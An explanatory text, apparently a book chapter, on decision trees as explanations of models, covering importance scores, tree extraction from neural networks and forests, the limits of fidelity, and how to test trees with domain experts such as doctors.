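The pump needs both attributes equally, but whichever comes second in the tree gets twice the importance score. An engineer looking at the drawing might make the opposite mistake and assume that the attribute at the top matters most. McTavish and colleagues repeated this with ten necessary attributes and two irrelevant ones. In three trees that made identical predictions, the importance scores varied widely, and some necessary attributes scored almost as low as the irrelevant ones.

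Averaging over the whole set does not solve the problem if duplicates remain, because the average counts the same way of deciding once for each tree that expresses it. When McTavish and colleagues removed duplicates from the reoffending trees, the estimated importance of previous offences rose, and age and juvenile crimes more often had no importance.

An expert can use this freedom to choose a convenient order for checking attributes. A doctor, for example, would rather start with a cheap test and skip an expensive one if the first result settles the decision. McTavish and colleagues assigned random costs to the attributes and had a program learn an inexpensive order for each tree. This lowered the average cost of a decision on all four of their main data sets without changing any decisions.

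### What the score leaves out

An exact search minimises the number of leaves using the attributes it is given, whether or not the expert understands them. Sivaprasad and colleagues, who used GOSDT for their heart disease study, noticed that the best tree may split a measurement at several nearby thresholds, which makes it harder to read. They therefore converted most measurements into the categories that Britain's National Health Service uses before running the program. The resulting tree was 90.9% accurate, but its 19 leaves were still too many for their experiment. To get trees with 6 to 10 leaves, they divided the patients by age and sex.

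The total number of errors can also hide an unreliable leaf. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek, 2024) shows a CART tree in which one leaf is right for only 57.1% of new cases, so a reader who takes that path as a rule would be wrong almost half the time. Nemecek and colleagues instead searched for the tree whose least accurate leaf was as accurate as possible. On the same data, their tree's weakest leaf was right 86.5% of the time, with similar overall accuracy. On the reoffending data, though, this approach lowered overall accuracy by about two percentage points compared with CART, and one leaf was still right for only 60% of new cases.

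For Shapiro's rook endgame, exact search might well find a correct tree smaller than the flat trees, which have about 96 nodes. But it would choose from the same 36 attributes, which don't include "Black has a good skewer", and it would penalize the attribute that takes 41 statements of code to compute no more than any other. Once a chess player had identified the obscure tests, an analyst could add a higher penalty for each use of one, and the search would still work because these penalties add up across branches.

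## Extracting a small tree from a complex model

Sometimes the most accurate classifier is more complex than a single tree, such as a neural network or a random forest. A neural network passes the attributes through layers of weighted sums, and nobody can read its thousands of weights as reasons. A random forest is a collection of trees, grown from different random samples, that vote on each case. A person might be able to read any one tree, but would have to combine the paths through all of them to understand the vote. An analyst can instead grow a small tree that imitates the complex model and show that tree to the expert.

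### Labelling cases with the complex model

The general procedure changes only where the classes come from:

1. Train a complex model, or take one that is already in use.
2. Collect cases. These can be the training cases, new records or artificial cases.
3. Have the complex model classify them, and use its answers as the labels.
4. Grow a tree from these labels.
5. Measure fidelity, the share of separate test cases on which the tree and the complex model agree.

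Fidelity differs from accuracy, because a tree that always gives the same answer as the complex model, even when that answer is wrong, has a fidelity of 100%. Any tree-growing method works for the fourth step. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that programs for finding optimal trees can be reused by replacing the true classes with the complex model's answers.

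The simplest version, which labels only the training cases, often gives poor results. Schaaf and colleagues therefore changed how the network learns. They penalised large weights, so that each unit depends on few attributes, and also penalised units that resemble one another. The first penalty makes the network's class boundaries more like the thresholds in a tree. Small trees then matched the network more closely than with the other penalties they tried. This method requires control over the training, so it can't be used on a model that a company has already bought.

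### Trepan

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, started from a weakness of ordinary tree growing. Fewer and fewer cases reach the lower nodes, so the program chooses the lower tests on little evidence. In Quinlan's thyroid tree, three patients decided the test on referral source. But a trained network can label as many cases as anyone cares to invent. Craven and Shavlik's program, Trepan, uses it this way:

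1. Label the training cases with the network.
2. Choose the unfinished node where a split could improve fidelity most. Its score is the share of cases that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. If fewer than 1,000 training cases reach the node, invent more that satisfy all the tests on its path, and have the network label them.
4. Find the best single test, then try adding conditions to it.
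5. Make a branch a leaf if further queries show that the network almost always gives one answer there.
6. Stop when the tree has 15 tests.

A node that receives 40% of the cases, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04, so it comes before a node that receives 5% of the cases, with 50% disagreement, which scores 0.025.

The added conditions give tests of the form "at least two of these three". An ordinary tree needs five tests to express that. The limit of 15 tests therefore says little about how much there is to read, and Craven and Shavlik also counted the separate conditions:

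| Data set | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: C4.5 | Accuracy: Trepan | Trepan's fidelity | Tests: C4.5 | Tests: Trepan | Conditions: Trepan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.8 |

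Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, though the difference on the promoter data was not statistically significant. On the protein data they were far smaller. On the other three data sets they had fewer tests but slightly to considerably more conditions, because each C4.5 test has only one condition. Craven and Shavlik concluded from these counts that the trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they did not test the trees with readers.

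The invented cases are a weak point because Trepan draws the value of each attribute separately, so it can produce unrealistic cases, such as a pregnant man. The network also classifies these cases, although its training data included nothing like them, and Trepan may add a test to the tree just to match the result.

### Model extraction with active sampling

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* describes a method that invents more realistic cases. The method fits several overlapping bell curves to the training data, each describing one cluster of cases. It still draws every attribute separately within a cluster, but the clusters preserve some of the links between attributes. If age and cholesterol rise together, for example, one cluster can hold younger patients with low cholesterol and another older patients with high cholesterol.

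To split a leaf, the program calculates how likely each cluster is to produce a case that satisfies the tests on the path to that leaf. It picks a cluster at random according to those probabilities and draws values only from the ranges those tests allow. An older method drew cases from the whole population and discarded those that did not reach the leaf. If one case in 1,000 reaches the leaf, the older method needs about a million draws to collect 1,000 cases.

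With enough invented cases, the extracted tree approaches the one a greedy program would grow from unlimited data, which makes it more stable. When the researchers extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model, using 20,000 cases for each choice, an average of 67% of the corresponding nodes in any two trees were identical, compared with 25% for the older method. An expert who reads one of these trees is therefore less likely to be studying an accident of sampling, as with Shapiro's 128 flat trees. A stable tree may still not match the complex model, because even the tree grown from unlimited data may be too small.

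The researchers' method had higher fidelity than CART on all 12 further combinations of data and model they tested. Some of the gains were small. For a random forest that classified breast tumours, the method scored 0.957 against CART's 0.945, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a forest trained on only 97 prostate cancer cases, it scored 0.900 against 0.818.

In the reader test, 46 graduate students who knew machine learning did at least as well with a 31-node tree as with a shorter rule list. The largest reported gap was on a question about which parts of the model mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, which 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list. The researchers also checked whether the correct answers according to the tree or rule list were true of the forest itself. Of the four questions they could check, the answers were true for all four with the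 tree and for three with the rule list. Few other reader tests include this check, without which people can score full marks for understanding a false description.

### Born-again trees

In 1996, Leo Breiman and Nong Shang used the name "born-again trees" for single trees grown from the answers of a collection of trees. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) describes a program that finds the smallest tree that gives exactly the same answer as the collection for every possible case, including unrecorded ones.

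Suppose three one-test trees vote on whether to stop a pump. The first votes to stop it if vibration is above 7 mm/s, the second if vibration is at least 5 mm/s, and the third if the temperature is at least 60 °C. The thresholds divide vibration into three bands and temperature into two, which makes six cells. The vote cannot change within a cell, so the program never needs any other threshold. It then builds up the answer by dynamic programming:

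- If the vote is the same throughout a region, the region needs no tests.
- Otherwise, try each threshold that divides the region. The depth is one more than that of the deeper of the two parts, and the program keeps the threshold with the lowest result.

For the three pump trees, this gives a tree of depth two:

```
temperature at least 60 °C?
  yes: vibration at least 5 mm/s?
         yes: stop
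         no:  run
  no:  vibration above 7 mm/s?
         yes: stop
         no:  run
```

It makes the same decisions as the two pump rules that came from the engineer's five-leaf tree, and she no longer has to count votes.

Real collections are less obliging. Vidal and colleagues grew forests of ten trees, each at most three tests deep, for six data sets on which a forest clearly beat a single CART tree. The averages were:

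| | Leaves | Depth | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest (all ten trees together) | 51.2 | at most 3 per tree | 80.4% |
| Exact tree with the least depth | 567.0 | 9.3 | 80.4% |
| Exact tree with the fewest leaves | 227.1 | 11.8 | 80.4% |
| Least-depth tree after pruning | 32.8 | 7.4 | 80.3% |

The exact trees are too large to read because most of their leaves describe cases that never occur. Ten trees can disagree in many ways about an impossible case, such as a pregnant man, and the exact tree has to reproduce them all. Vidal and colleagues therefore removed every test that had no training cases on one side. For breast cancer, this cut the tree from 2,279 leaves to 36. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training case, but it is no longer guaranteed to agree on other cases. An auditor may want that guarantee if the model will soon be used on a new kind of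 patient.

Even the pruned trees average three times as many leaves as the largest tree in Piltaver and colleagues' survey. The forests were also tiny compared with scikit-learn's default, which is 100 trees with no depth limit. Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest tree that exactly matches a forest is NP-hard, and that even checking whether a given tree matches is NP-hard. Their faster method still matches the forest exactly but produces trees with about 20% more leaves.

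Another approach keeps the collection but removes unnecessary trees. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) cites a 2025 method by Emine, Vidal and colleagues that prunes collections without changing their behaviour. The reader then has fewer trees to understand, but must still combine their votes to follow a prediction.

### What a fidelity of 95% can hide

Suppose a complex model monitors 1,000 pumps, 50 of which carry seawater. It stops all 50, because corrosion makes them dangerous, and it stops 150 of the others. Tree C matches the model on the other 950 pumps but does not test for seawater, so it lets those 50 run. Tree D makes scattered errors instead.

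| | Tree C | Tree D |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on 950 ordinary pumps | 950 (100%) | 902 (94.9%) |
| Agreement on 50 seawater pumps | 0 (0%) | 48 (96%) |
| Overall fidelity | 95% | 95% |

An engineer who reads tree C will be wrong about every seawater pump, and the overall fidelity figure does not reveal this. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for reasoning about trees, reports fidelity for every leaf of an extracted tree, but that would not help much here either. In tree C, 850 pumps reach "run", and the complex model agrees on 800 of them, or 94%. This figure does not single out the seawater pumps because no test separates them from the others.

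To measure fidelity for a group, someone has to name the group and count its cases separately. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues did this for sex and race in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), using data on income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They tested four popular explanation methods, some of which describe a single decision and others the whole model. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and was as much as 21% below the average for disadvantaged groups. Giving the groups more equal weight when fitting the description reduced the gaps but did not remove them.

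High fidelity may also be easy to reach. The complex model lets 800 of the 1,000 pumps run, so a tree with the single leaf "run" already has 80% fidelity. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) recommends comparing a description with a simple baseline like this one and checking its fit in the regions that matter for its intended use. In the paper's experiments on descriptions of single decisions, the fit was markedly worse close to the case being described than across the wider neighbourhood over which people usually average it.

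An extracted tree may also fail to repeat the model's mistakes, which is a problem for an auditor looking for them. In Craven and Shavlik's promoter results, the network was wrong on 9.4% of the test cases, Trepan's tree was wrong on 12.4%, and the two disagreed on 14.3%. With two classes, they disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right, so both were wrong on the same (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3)/2 = 3.75% of cases. The tree therefore repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes, and an auditor studying it would have had little chance of finding the rest.

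More complex models may make all this worse. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted small models around single cases and found that the fidelity of ordinary trees fell sharply as the network gained layers. Fidelity fell less for trees with gradual thresholds. But a gradual threshold sends a case partly down both branches, so the reader can no longer follow a single path.

### Favouring general concepts

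Two trees with the same fidelity can test different attributes, and an analyst can use this freedom to pick the ones that readers know. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, changed Trepan to prefer general concepts. They took these from an ontology, a formal map of a subject that records which concepts are narrower versions of others. The program multiplies the information gain of each attribute by

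log(number of concepts it covers) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

The small loan example has 13 concepts. Gender covers four of them (itself, male, female and an empty concept that falls under every other), so it keeps log 4 / log 13 = 54% of its gain. A concept with only the empty one beneath it covers two and keeps 27%, so its original gain must be more than twice gender's for the tree to split on it instead.

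Confalonieri and colleagues tested the result on 63 students, friends and acquaintances, who used trees about either loans or heart disease:

| Task | Correct: Trepan | Correct: with ontology | Time: Trepan | Time: with ontology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement about the tree | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Say what would change a decision | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

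The trees built with the ontology were slightly simpler, but their advantage on the first two tasks remained after the researchers accounted for size. This is some of the best evidence that the choice of tests affects comprehensibility separately from the number of leaves. Fidelity fell only slightly, from 92.75% to 92.64% for loans and from 89.25% to 88.17% for heart disease.

It is less clear that the method would suit domain experts, because general concepts are familiar to people outside a field, whereas a cardiologist may find a specific measurement more natural. *Concept Tree* (2019), another variant of Trepan, instead groups related attributes under concepts, but Confalonieri and colleagues noted that nobody had tested its trees on readers.

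A more serious problem is that the tree can never test attributes missing from the ontology, because their gain becomes zero. The loan ontology had no concept for credit history or education, so the tree grown with it left both out. If the network relied on credit history, an applicant could understand that tree quickly and still not know that it did.

### Describing the complex model or replacing it

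Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should not use simplified descriptions of complex models for high-stakes decisions at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a description that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader does not know when. If it were never wrong, it could replace the model. Either way, it adds a second model that someone has to check. Rudin recommends training a readable model from the start, and reports that this often causes no significant loss of accuracy on records with meaningful attributes.

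The exact born-again trees are an exception to one step of this argument, because they always make the same predictions as the forest. But a tree with 2,279 leaves is no more readable than the forest it replaces. The rest of the argument stands, and Rudin strengthens it by pointing out that a description can match a model's predictions while using different attributes. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

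A description can also lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and described it with rules that mentioned neither. The rules had a fidelity of 98.2%. Of the law students who saw the model itself, 9.1% would have trusted it enough to use it, compared with 88% of those who saw only the rules. Only 41 students took part, divided among four versions, but the difference is very large. Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that even a description with perfect fidelity can mislead, because when two attributes always have the same value, the description can use the harmless one while the model uses the other.

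Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's, so training a network first seems useful even for someone who only wants a good small tree, contrary to Rudin's advice. But C4.5 is a greedy program, and neither Craven and Shavlik nor Confalonieri and colleagues compared Trepan with an exact search. Imitating a network can also reduce accuracy. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied simple linear formulas fitted to networks that predict numbers. Several matched their network closely but predicted the real outcomes worse than linear formulas trained directly on the data. Anyone who wants a tree to replace the complex model should therefore compare its accuracy with that of the best small tree learned from the original records.

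The case for extraction is stronger when a model is already in use and the auditor cannot replace it. The tree extracted from the diabetes forest, for example, gave a low risk to patients over 50 with high cholesterol who also had certain other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no medical connection, but suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. The records were consistent with this explanation, since similar patients with no earlier visit had a higher risk than those with one. A hospital that followed the forest might have withdrawn preventive care from patients whom that care was keeping healthy. Ranking the forest's attributes by influence did not reveal the problem, because none of these diagnoses was in the top 40.

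The researchers confirmed that the pattern they found in the tree was also present in the forest and in the data. This answers much of Rudin's objection, because an error in the tree then wastes some of the auditor's time instead of misleading her. *ShapShift* (2026) includes a similar safeguard. It uses an extracted tree to explain why a model's predictions change from one set of cases to another, and reports how much of the change the tree leaves unexplained.

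An auditor who can query the model can change one attribute at a time. If she changes only the defendant's race and the bail decision changes, the model uses race, even if the rules don't mention it. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore different descriptions of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted the model.

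## Testing the result with domain experts

A few researchers have shown learned rules to specialists. Most recorded whether the specialists would accept the rules, which is easier to ask about than whether they understood them.

### The soybean rules

The best-known success is still the Illinois soybean program, whose learned rules outperformed the plant pathologist's own, and he then adopted them. Michalski and Chilausky reported the comparison in *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples* (1999, reprinted from 1980), and Gaines adds that the pathologist decided to use the learned rules in teaching.

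Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983), put both kinds of rules into a program that offers one or more diagnoses for each plant. They tried it on 340 cases:

| | Learned rules | Pathologists' rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 97.6% | 71.8% |
| Correct diagnosis among those offered | 100% | 96.9% |
| No diagnosis offered | 0% | 2.1% |
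| Diagnoses offered per case | 2.64 | 2.90 |

The pathologists' rules nearly always included the right disease, but they were much worse at putting it first.

The two sets also differed in form. The pathologists separated symptoms that matter most from symptoms that only confirm a diagnosis, and the program gave the two groups weights of 0.8 and 0.2. For powdery mildew, the main signs are an outbreak in August or September, abnormal leaves and mildew on the upper leaf surface. Low rainfall and a normal or high temperature only confirm the diagnosis. A plant with all three main signs and one of the two confirming signs scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

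The learned rules had no such division. The rule for purple seed stain lists eight conditions, including purple seeds and normal plant height. It then gives an alternative, normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, which doesn't mention purple. The alternative was presumably enough to tell the disease from the other 16 in the examples, but it is an odd way to describe purple seed stain.

A pathologist could work with such rules partly because the vocabulary was already familiar. The team chose 41 attributes that were relevant to diagnosis and that a grower could check in the field, and left out distinctions too fine to affect the diagnosis. Still, the evidence that the rules were comprehensible is one expert's decision to adopt them, and Gaines wrote that others had not widely repeated the experience.

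### What doctors objected to

Pazzani and colleagues asked medical experts how willing they would be to use learned rules in practice. Their study, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2018, first appeared in 2001), used data on dementia screening and the risk of intellectual disability. For each, a program learned rules with and without monotonicity constraints, which fix the direction in which an attribute may affect the prediction. For example, if doctors know that a poor memory score makes dementia more likely, the constrained program cannot learn a rule in which a poor score counts against dementia.

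The experts were on average more willing to use the constrained rules, which respected what doctors already knew and were at least as accurate as the others on these two problems. But the constraint is limited. It would not remove the test on referral source from Quinlan's thyroid tree, because a referral source has no direction.

An expert's willingness to use a rule is also a doubtful measure of whether she understands it, since she may be just as willing to use a false rule that matches her beliefs. Constraining the tree can hide a real problem. If the tree extracted from the diabetes forest had not been allowed to lower a patient's risk for extra diagnoses, the auditor would not have seen from it that the forest did so.

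*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) describes a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a tree's rules because they were too short. The experts preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that gives every attribute a weight for or against the diagnosis. The paper also cites 2003 work by Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač, who kept the short rules but listed "supporting factors" beside them, which are attributes that the rule does not need but that differ clearly between patients with and without the disease. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors added.

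The complaint follows from how trees grow. Once a few tests have separated the classes, a further symptom that agrees with them has no information gain, so the program never adds it. A tree therefore tends to leave out the confirming signs in the pathologists' rules, and a doctor used to weighing six findings sees a diagnosis based on two.

### Plausible rules and short rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility, which researchers often treat as the same property. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. The one-leaf pump tree is perfectly comprehensible because people can apply it without mistakes, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation.

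They illustrate the difference with elephants. "It has a trunk" is enough to distinguish an elephant from other animals, but it gives a poor idea of what an elephant is. A longer description (heavy, large, grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk) gives a better one, although the extra conditions don't help to identify the animal.

The researchers showed paid online workers pairs of learned rules, one short and one long, that covered similar numbers of cases. The workers indicated on a five-point scale which rule was more plausible. The correlation below is Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive if the workers preferred the longer rule.

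| Subject | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

Of the four topics, only cities and mushrooms gave statistically significant results, and in both, people preferred longer rules.

Part of the preference for longer rules may come from misreading "and". In everyday speech, "friends and colleagues" usually means both groups together, but in a rule, "and" means that a case must meet both conditions. The researchers repeated the experiment on cities and mushrooms with an entrance quiz that included rules with contradictory conditions. Only people who noticed the contradiction could answer those questions correctly. The preference disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28).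 The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Evidently, many readers don't notice when a rule can never apply.

In a third experiment, on films, the workers saw how many cases each rule covered and how often it was right. They favoured the rule that was right more often (0.24), but the number of cases had no significant effect (−0.08). In one pair, the first rule was right for 52% of 995 films and the second for 53% of 55 films. The second figure is far less certain, so a difference of one percentage point is no reason to prefer the second rule. If doctors read trees the same way, they will overrate a leaf that is right for all three of its patients.

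The workers were not experts, and the researchers deliberately chose subjects on which the workers could not judge whether a rule was true, as endocrinologists can in their own field. But the results agree with what Kononenko's doctors said and with the 2011 experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students in that experiment found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject and smaller ones easier when they did not.

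Shorter rules have the better case when someone has to use them. Deeper questions slowed readers down in Piltaver and colleagues' survey, and an extra condition is one more thing to look up or get wrong. A short rule is also easier to refute, because it makes a claim about more cases, and for the same reason its accuracy is usually better established. Two learned rules about mushrooms show the choice:

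- Poisonous if the smell is foul. This covers 2,160 mushrooms without an error.
- Poisonous if the veil is white, the gills are close together, there are no bruises, there is one ring, and the stalk above the ring is silky. This covers 2,192 mushrooms without an error.

The first rule is better for someone sorting a basket of mushrooms. The second gives more detail about what the mushrooms look like, so it may suit someone learning to recognise them. Similarly, a short tree suits a nurse who classifies patients by hand or a reviewer who has to check every path, but a doctor who must justify one diagnosis to a colleague also needs the supporting evidence.

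A team can use the short tree to make the decision and list supporting factors at each leaf. The extra evidence may make wrong diagnoses more convincing as well as correct ones. The team would need to measure this effect, because asking doctors which version they prefer will not reveal it.

### Michie's three grades of machine learning

Michie proposed a stricter standard than approval in 1988. He divided learning programs into three grades, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, define as follows:

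- A **weak** learner predicts better as it gets more data.
- A **strong** learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules.
- An **ultra-strong** learner also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who has only studied the training data.

A neural network is normally a weak learner, while a program like ID3 is a strong one by this definition, even when nobody can read its trees. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) sets a stricter requirement for the second grade, that people can comprehend the form of the output, and Shapiro's flat trees would fail it. The third grade depends on what people can do afterwards, so applying it doesn't require agreement on what counts as comprehensible. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point and recommends the third grade as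 a central goal for AI systems that do science.

The comparison with studying the data matters because a doctor who spends an hour with a tree may improve simply from thinking about thyroid patients for that long. The tree meets Michie's standard only if she learns more from it than she would from the patients' records.

### Rules that helped people and a rule that did harm

Muggleton and colleagues describe their experiment as the first demonstration of the third grade. They disguised the family relation "grandparent" as a fictitious chemistry problem about which substances react. A learning program found the correct rules from a handful of examples, but only one of 22 cognitive science students did so after studying the same examples.

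The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases before they saw the program's rules, and 5.24 afterward. Practice could explain some of the improvement, but a second group of 21, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, so the rules clearly helped.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held, so someone who guessed yes or no would get 2.5 of them right on average. A score of 1.76 suggests that many students gave no answer until they had a rule to follow. The students were also familiar with Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in. And because the chemistry was invented, they had no existing beliefs that the rules could contradict, whereas a doctor reading a thyroid tree has many.

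In a separate experiment with 78 students, the same team presented rules for family relations and asked for a meaningful name for each. Students who gave the "ancestor" rule a correct name answered an average of 5.75 of 7 questions about it correctly, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Finding the name may not have caused the better answers, but asking an expert to name a branch is an easy way to check whether she has recognised what it describes, as with the skewer in the rook endgame.

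Learned rules can also make people worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation as

effect = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after studying only the examples

and call the explanation harmful if the result is negative. They first tried to teach noughts and crosses to three groups, two of them mostly adults and one of schoolchildren, and found no consistent effect. The adults already knew the game and the children were overwhelmed. The researchers then disguised the game as a contest for territories on islands, in which the winning combinations are the same but harder to recognise.

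They analysed 58 online participants with middling scores at the start. Half of them received explanations with their training examples, based on rules that a program had learned, and the other half received only the examples and the correct moves. The results depended on how far ahead the player had to look:

| Position | What the learned rule requires, in terms of noughts and crosses | Effect of the explanation |
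|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | None observed |
| Win in two moves | Make two threats at once and leave the opponent none | Better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one threat, so that after the reply you have a position you can win in two moves | Worse (p = 0.005) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

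Ai and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that a rule helps only if people can take in all of it and using it is less work than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule saves no work because a player can just look for the winning square. The two-move rule replaces a search through the opponent's replies with a count of threats. The three-move rule has seven parts. When participants described their strategies for these positions, the online group covered about two parts and a group of students covered about four. The researchers think people learned a fragment of the rule and applied it as if it were complete.

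Ai and colleagues took the limits of two and four parts from the same experiment the limits are meant to explain, so their explanation needs a test on another problem. The student sample was also too small to be conclusive, with seven people in one group and two in the other. Still, the harm in the online group is a reason to be careful with deep trees. An expert who remembers only the first three of seven tests on a path might do better with her own judgement. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching such material in smaller pieces, each with its own goal.

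Performance improved, but few people could explain their decisions. In the online group with explanations, only 2 of 37 descriptions of a two-move win were complete and unambiguous, compared with 1 of 33 in the group without them. A team that needs experts to justify their decisions has to test that ability separately.

### A test with ten experts

Suppose a hospital has a new thyroid tree and ten endocrinologists who had no part in making it. The team could test the tree like this:

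1. Collect cases that the program has never seen and whose diagnoses are certain. Divide 20 of them into two sets of ten.
2. Have each doctor classify one set without the tree. This has to come first, because she cannot forget the tree once she has seen it.
3. Give her a fixed time to study the tree, and have her classify the other set with it. Half the doctors should get the sets in the opposite order, so that an easier set does not favour the tree. Mix in two extra cases that the tree gets wrong, and score them separately.
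4. Show her 20 further cases and ask what the tree would answer, and why. Include several on which the tree departs from ordinary clinical judgement.
5. Show her two branches of similar size, one of which the team has altered, for example by swapping the diagnoses at two leaves. Ask her to mark anything she thinks is wrong, without saying how many errors there are.
6. Record her answers and times throughout, and ask for her opinion of the tree only at the end.

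The second branch in step 5 checks for false alarms, since a doctor who objects to everything will also find the planted error. The team should also compare each doctor with herself. Piltaver and colleagues did this because their participants varied so much, and they kept their survey under 100 questions in case a longer one affected the answers.

Step 4 produces 200 answers, but they are worth less than 200 answers from different people. A doctor who misreads one threshold will get every case that depends on it wrong. Let ρ be the correlation between answers from the same doctor, which is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different doctors and 1 if each doctor is either always right or always wrong. If a share p of the answers is correct, the 95% margin of error is roughly

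2.26 × √( p(1 − p)/200 × (1 + 19ρ) )

The 19 is the number of other answers from the same doctor, and 2.26 is the usual multiplier for a sample of ten people. If the doctors predict 80% of the tree's answers correctly, the margins are:

| ρ | Equivalent number of independent answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±6.4 points |
| 0.05 | 103 | ±8.9 points |
| 0.1 | 69 | ±10.9 points |
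| 0.2 | 42 | ±14.0 points |

The team can estimate ρ from the results, though only roughly with ten doctors. Giving each doctor more cases helps little. If ρ is 0.1, doubling the cases from 20 to 40 per doctor reduces the margin of error only from 10.9 to 10.0 points, whereas 20 doctors with ten cases each would reduce it to 8.2 points with the original total of 200 answers.

To measure the gain from the tree, the team subtracts each doctor's score without it from her score with it, which removes differences in general skill. But each score is now based on only ten cases. With accuracy around 80% and ρ at 0.1, chance alone gives these differences a standard deviation of about 17 points, so the margin of error for the average gain is 2.26 × 17/√10, or about 12 points, and wider if the tree helps some doctors more than others. An observed rise from 80% to 90% could therefore be due to chance,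 and the test would miss a true gain of 12 points about half the time.

A gain could also come from practice, because every doctor uses the tree in her second round. Michie's standard requires a control group that studies the training cases instead of using the tree. With five doctors in each group, however, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 25 points, so a hospital with ten doctors would learn almost nothing from the comparison.

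Each doctor gives only one answer on the planted error. If seven of the ten find it, the share of similar doctors who would find it could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If none find it, that share is probably below 31%, which is clear enough to act on.

### Signs that the test has failed

The accuracy score can hide the worst outcome, which is doctors approving whatever the tree decides. If the tree is right 95% of the time and doctors alone are right 80% of the time, a doctor who copies every answer gains 15 percentage points and looks like a success. The two extra cases in step 3 reveal the copying, because she will repeat the tree's mistakes and probably miss the planted error. A hospital may still want the 95% accuracy, but it should not then count her approval as a check on the tree.

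A doctor can also score well at predicting the tree's answers without understanding the tree. If it agrees with ordinary clinical judgement on 14 of the 20 cases, she could get those 14 right by giving her own diagnosis, without ever looking at the tree. The team should check her answers on the other six. If she gives her own diagnosis there too, her agreement with the tree reflects what she already believed. The planted-error test has the same weakness if the error contradicts a textbook, because she can spot it without following the path. A better test alters a threshold so that the branch still looks reasonable but gives wrong answers on cases she has in front of her.

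If doctors do no better with the tree than without it, the team should find out why. The doctors may already be as accurate as the tree, like the adults who knew noughts and crosses, in which case the test doesn't show whether they can read it. If the tree is more accurate than they are, the team should go back to step 4. The doctors need a clearer tree if they cannot predict its answers. If they predict the answers correctly but still overrule them, they understand the tree but disagree with it, and the team should ask them why before changing anything.
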